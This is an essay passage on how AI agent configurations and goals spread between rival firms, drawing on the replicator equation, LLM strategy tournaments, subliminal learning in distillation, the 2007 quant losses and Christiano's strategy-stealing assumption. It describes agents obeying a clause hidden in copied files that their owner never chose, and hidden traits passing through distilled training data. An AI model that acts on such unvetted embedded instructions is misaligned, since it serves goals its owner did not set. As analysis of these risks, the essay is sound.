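Such cancers are rare because a cell has to survive the journey to another animal and then avoid rejection as foreign tissue. An agent's files don't have these difficulties, since a text file works on any server with the right software. Suppose Anna tells her research subagents to publish their most useful notes as skills in a public library, and one of them publishes its advice on large companies. Other firms install it, and the habit survives even if Anna's firm closes. Selection could then go on improving the skill at other firms for many years, whereas selection on a tumour confined to one body ends when that body dies. Anna's reset every ten days would clear the habit from her own fleet but not from the other firms.

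## Rival owners who copy the winning agent

Rivals can copy a successful firm even if its agents publish nothing. Suppose that after two years, when Anna has 43 accounts and Boris has 15, Boris hires one of her clerks, who brings a copy of Anna's folder. If the files work as well for him, his accounts also start to grow by 20% a quarter. Two years later Anna has 185 accounts and Boris has 64. Her share of the total, which rose while the firms ran different files, has stayed at about 74% since they began running the same ones.

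Every account now has the same files, so the covariance between growth and the files in the Price equation is zero, and competition can no longer sort the two owners by strategy. But Anna's files went from 74% of the accounts to all of them in a day, and Boris is still in business.

### How copying the successful produces selection

Suppose one of ten owners has a winning configuration, and each quarter a fifth of the owners without it adopt it. After t quarters, the share of owners without it is 0.9 × 0.8^t. On average, about three owners have it after one quarter, seven after five and nine after ten. If instead nobody copied it, all owners started with the same number of accounts, and the winner's accounts grew by 20% a quarter against 5% for the rest, the winning configuration would run about 30% of all accounts after ten quarters.

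The example assumes that everyone can tell who is winning, but real owners see only a few rivals' results, and those results are partly luck. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (a 1996 working paper, published in a journal in 1998), Schlag asked what rule people should follow if each of them sees only one other person's choice and result per round. He looked for rules that never lower expected earnings, whatever the choices pay. Any such rule has to work by imitation, and the best one is to ignore people who did worse and copy those who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did.

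This rule leads to the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that multiply according to their success. Let p be the share of owners with Anna's files, a their average growth, b the average growth of the others, and R the gap between the best and worst possible results. An owner without the files meets one who has them with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse meeting is equally likely. Each meeting leads to a switch with a probability equal to the gap in results divided by R. Lucky and unlucky results average out, so the net change is:

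Δp = p(1 − p)(a − b)/R

The average growth of all owners is ḡ = pa + (1 − p)b, which makes (1 − p)(a − b) equal to a − ḡ. Therefore:

Δp = p(a − ḡ)/R

The files spread at a rate proportional to their advantage over the average, as a gene would, although no owner has died or had offspring. If a is 20%, b is 5% and R is 100 percentage points, the share takes about 30 quarters to rise from 10% to 90%. The equation is an approximation in a finite population, but Schlag shows that it is a good one over a limited number of rounds if the population is large.

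A simpler rule, "copy anyone who did better", can spread a configuration that does better more often instead of one that earns more on average. Suppose one configuration always earns 2% a quarter, while another earns nothing 60% of the time and 10% the rest of the time, an average of 4%. When their owners compare results, the first looks better 60% of the time, so it spreads. Under the proportional rule, the second spreads instead, because it wins by eight points and loses by only two.

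Schlag's derivation also assumes that a given choice has the same average payoff for everyone who makes it. For agents, this means that a configuration works equally well for any owner, which is what the swap test is meant to check. The equation describes how fast configurations spread if this assumption holds, but it is not evidence for the assumption.

Harré applies the replicator equation to sets of rules that spread between firms, and subtracts the cost of monitoring and enforcement from each set's score. Anna's rule that a person must check each new version takes staff time, so in this model it would spread only if it earned more than it cost.

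### Copying the method and keeping the goal

If Boris copies only Anna's trading rules, he gets a better tool. Farmers who adopted a neighbour's plough still grew what they wanted, and the ploughs did not replace them. Selection among trading methods would then act on the configuration, because we could predict which methods become common better from the configuration files than from their owners. But what the firms do with their profits would still depend on the owners.

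The agents displace the owners in this respect too only if the copied files carry goals with them. A clause of Anna's mandate could spread by hitchhiking, which means becoming common because it is passed on with something else that people want. The lethal mutation in the bull Chief's descendants spread this way, alongside his genes for milk. A clause can hitchhike if it is in the files that rivals copy, they don't remove it, and it reduces growth by less than the rest of the folder increases it.

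OpenClaw's file layout makes it fairly likely that a rival who copies an agent will also copy instructions he didn't choose. Boris would replace USER.md, which describes Anna, but AGENTS.md holds operating rules and standing orders together. Suppose Anna's AGENTS.md contains her trading rules and, near the end, a clause telling her agents to publish useful notes as public skills. Boris wants the trading rules and doesn't read to the end, so his agents start publishing too. If eight rivals copy Anna's folder and one in five deletes the clause, about seven of the nine owners will have it, although only Anna chose it.

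In this case, it is unclear whether Boris's agents count as obedient, because they follow an instruction in his own files that he never meant to give. An agent that serves its owner's intentions has good reason to ask about an instruction its owner didn't write, and if Boris's agents asked, he could delete it.

A mandate to expand could spread in the same way, copied along with something useful. An owner who used to live off her profits might copy Anna's folder for its trading rules and find a year later that her own firm has reinvested everything. If she objects and changes the mandate, her goals still govern the firm, but if she leaves it in place, the firm's goal now comes from the copied file. Whether selection acts on goals as well as methods therefore depends on how often people keep defaults that came with something useful.

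Once all the owners use the same trading method, differences in their goals matter more. An owner who spends part of her profits, or keeps a costly rule like Clara's, falls behind the others, and she no longer has a better method to make up for it.

### Skills and distillation

How much of a mandate reaches a rival depends on how the rival copies.

| Channel | What the rival gets | What happens to the mandate |
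|---|---|---|
| The whole folder | Every rule and note, exactly | It comes along unless the rival deletes it |
| One skill file | A written procedure for one task | It stays behind, apart from any instructions inside the skill |
| Distillation | Behaviour learned from examples of the agent's output | It passes on mainly where it shaped those examples |
| Watching the trades | Guesses about the rules | It stays behind |

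Skill files are the easiest channel for copying because their authors write them to be shared. But a skill contains its author's judgements about what matters, such as which warning signs to report or ignore, and an owner who installs it will seldom review each one.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so the copier doesn't need the original's files or weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had made by training existing open models on the written reasoning of its large model R1. If Anna sold her agents' market reports, Boris could use a few thousand of them to train a model that writes similar ones. Boris's model would probably not learn a rule that rarely affects the reports, such as what to do in a crash.

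Distillation can pass on traits that seem unrelated to the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference transferred only when both models were built from the same starting model or closely related ones. Owners who rent the same model would meet that condition, and they would not find the preference by reading the training examples. It is unknown whether a goal as complicated as a business mandate could spread this way.

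### Tournaments among strategies

There are no good data on owners who copy one another's agents, but several researchers have run tournaments in which successful AI strategies replace unsuccessful ones. Most use the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The calculation is the same whether a losing player dies or copies the winner's strategy.

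In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each, and turned them into code. Twelve players, each with one of these attitudes, played 1,000 rounds against every other player. A player chosen with probability proportional to its score then replaced a random player with a copy of itself, and this continued until all the players had the same attitude. The researchers ran each setting 100 times.

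When the three attitudes started out equally common, the aggressive one would have taken over in a third of runs by chance. It took over in 14% of runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies and 4% with Claude's. When eight of the twelve players started as aggressive, it took over in 66% and 36% of runs respectively. Aggression did better after the models were asked to criticise and rewrite their strategies. With the rewritten strategies and a 10% chance that any move would flip by accident, it took over from an equal start in 28% and 37% of runs. Which attitude spread therefore depended on the model, the prompt and what most players were already doing.

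*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that newer models still favoured cooperation in populations of twelve. It also notes that this does not fit well with the larger simulation in which users switched to a more successful peer's AI and newer models made results worse for the group as a whole.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let the models choose each move themselves. Their main tournaments had 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each phase, strategies that scored above average gained players and the others lost them. The researchers gave both models the same prompt, so the tournaments resemble the half of the swap test that varies the configuration and holds the owner fixed.

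The results depended heavily on how long the players could expect to keep playing each other. When each round had a 25% chance of being the last, the more advanced models and their classic rivals kept two players each through all five phases. When the chance was 75%, the Google model grew from two players to 16 and the OpenAI model died out. The Google model had cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and the OpenAI model in 95.7%. When the chance was 10%, the OpenAI model rose to three players and the Google model stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

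These games also show a limit to Schlag's argument for imitation. In his basic model, copying raises average earnings because a choice's payoff doesn't depend on how many people make it, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it does. The Google model prospered in the harshest tournament partly by exploiting cooperators, and its copies then had almost none left to exploit. Players who nearly always defect against each other earn about 1 point a move, a third of what they would earn by cooperating. Rivals who correctly copy a winner can therefore all end up earning less than before.

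### August 2007

Hedge fund losses in August 2007 show what can happen when many owners use similar methods. In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable funds that traded shares by computer model suddenly lost large sums, and newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. Other kinds of hedge fund reported no major losses on the first two days of these losses.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' own trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold those that had done better. The strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and regained 5.92% on Friday, leaving a loss of only 0.43% for the whole week.

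Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell their holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages or other loans. The sales moved the prices of shares that other funds with similar methods also held. Those funds then sold to limit their own losses, which moved prices further. They call this explanation tentative. Their follow-up (Khandani and Lo, 2011) points to two waves of selling, on the mornings of 1 and 6 August, and to a temporary withdrawal of the money that normally keeps trading smooth.

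The episode is evidence about similar strategies rather than copied ones. Researchers had published the simulated strategy in 1990, and many funds could have arrived at something like it independently. But the effect would be the same if ten owners had Anna's folder, because when one had to sell, the other nine would hold the same shares.

It also shows that owners can still matter when their methods are alike. A fund that followed the simulated strategy without extra borrowing and held on all week lost 0.43%, while one that closed its positions on Thursday evening lost about 6.4%. Borrowing widened the difference. With eight dollars of positions for each dollar of capital, the three-day loss would have been about 27%, enough to make many lenders demand their money back. Survival then depended on how much an owner had borrowed and whether the lenders were patient, and a rival can't acquire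 either by copying a trading rule. If such differences between owners last and pass to successors, selection among owners can continue after their strategies become identical.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a crash. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) with a model of firms that choose between a common ranking algorithm and their own less accurate judgement.

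Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. A shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, and second or third 25% of the time each. Each firm's interviewers rank the good applicant first only 45% of the time, but the two firms' interviewers make different mistakes. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good applicant 75% of the time. If both use interviewers, the figure is 77%, because the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake.

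Each firm nevertheless does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good applicant 37.5% of the time with the algorithm and 37.2% with interviewers. If its rival uses interviewers, the figures are 42.2% and 38.7%. So both firms adopt the algorithm and do slightly worse than when both used interviewers.

Copying can therefore spread a configuration through a whole industry without benefiting the industry, even if nobody makes a mistake and all the agents are obedient.

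### What keeps rivals different

Successful firms try to withhold the information rivals need to imitate them. Khandani and Lo note that hedge funds don't disclose their strategies because doing so would hurt their investors. Complexity used to protect firms too. In *What Is Strategy?* (1996), the management scholar Michael Porter argued that rivals struggle to match many activities that depend on one another. If a rival has a 90% chance of copying each of ten such activities correctly, it has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A leaked folder removes this protection because it gives Boris all ten at once, and he doesn't need to understand any of them. Owners of agents probably have to rely more on passwords and contracts than earlier firms did.

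Copied files may also need things that weren't in the folder. Anna's rules might refer to a private database of company visits that Boris's agents can't access. The same rules could also cost Boris more to follow. If each trade costs him an extra 0.2% of the account and the agents make 50 trades a quarter, his quarterly growth falls from 20% to 10%. A firm with more capital, cheaper loans or better customers can keep its lead even after everyone has copied its agent.

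An agent can also earn more simply because its method differs from its rivals'. The simulated strategy in Khandani and Lo's paper earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs, and 0.13% in 2007. They attribute the decline partly to competition and the growth in money devoted to such strategies, along with better technology and calmer markets. Suppose Anna's files earn 20% a quarter for one user and two percentage points less for each additional user, while the alternative earns 5%. With eight users, each earns 6%. A ninth would reduce that to 4%, so copying stops at eight. The owners who copied last have gained almost nothing, and the next large gain will go to someone who finds a different method.

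Barriers to copying can protect a better way of working. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn a skill from the best person they know and copy one another's ways of using AI. Some use AI as a complement, taking its suggestions but doing the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce most of the result. The model assumes that people who use AI as a substitute make fewer learning errors on average but vary less, so fewer of them surpass the person they learned from.

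In one comparison, populations that adopted the substitute were ahead at first, but those that adopted the complement overtook them after 18 generations. When anyone could copy anyone, the substitute still took over, because people copied whoever was doing better at the time. In a single run with 1,000 people divided into three groups and 85% of encounters within a group, the complement won. Across repeated runs, it spread reliably only when that share was above about 90%.

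Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, and the result depends on the assumed loss of variety. But it suggests that secrecy between firms has a benefit, because firms that can't easily copy each other keep more methods in use. If Boris can copy Anna's most profitable files in an afternoon, a slower method that would have been better in five years may lose its last user before anyone finds out.

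### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed a much larger version of this question in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that a player in certain board games can't be at a disadvantage if that player could also use any winning plan the opponent has. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If humans start with 99% of the world's resources and the assumption holds, they can expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

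Copying would protect the goals of rival owners. Boris's share of resources stopped falling the day he got Anna's folder. If every owner can copy every winning method and leave out the clauses they don't like, no goal would lose resources merely because someone with another goal was cleverer. Selection would continue among methods, while each owner's goals kept the share of resources they had when the copying began.

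Christiano treats this as an assumption to examine and discusses ways it could fail. For example, people may not know how to build AI that serves them as well as a hostile AI serves itself. Obedient agents remove that obstacle but not others. Critics point out that people need food and safety while they wait and an AI may not, and that people who care about others are easier to threaten.

Some goals also limit how an owner can pursue them. Even if Clara had every file that Anna has, her rule against buying shares in arms makers would still slow her growth. She could keep pace by buying the shares now and spending the profits on peace campaigns later, but then her agents would be doing what she wanted to avoid. Strategy-stealing works for goals that can wait, such as leaving a fortune to a hospital, but not for goals about how to behave in the meantime.

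Goals also differ in how easily an agent can tell whether it is achieving them. Christiano warned in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will help people more with goals they can measure than with goals they can't. Anna's agents can check every evening whether they made money. Deciding whether a company counts as an arms maker can take judgement, which Clara can't get by copying a more profitable rival.
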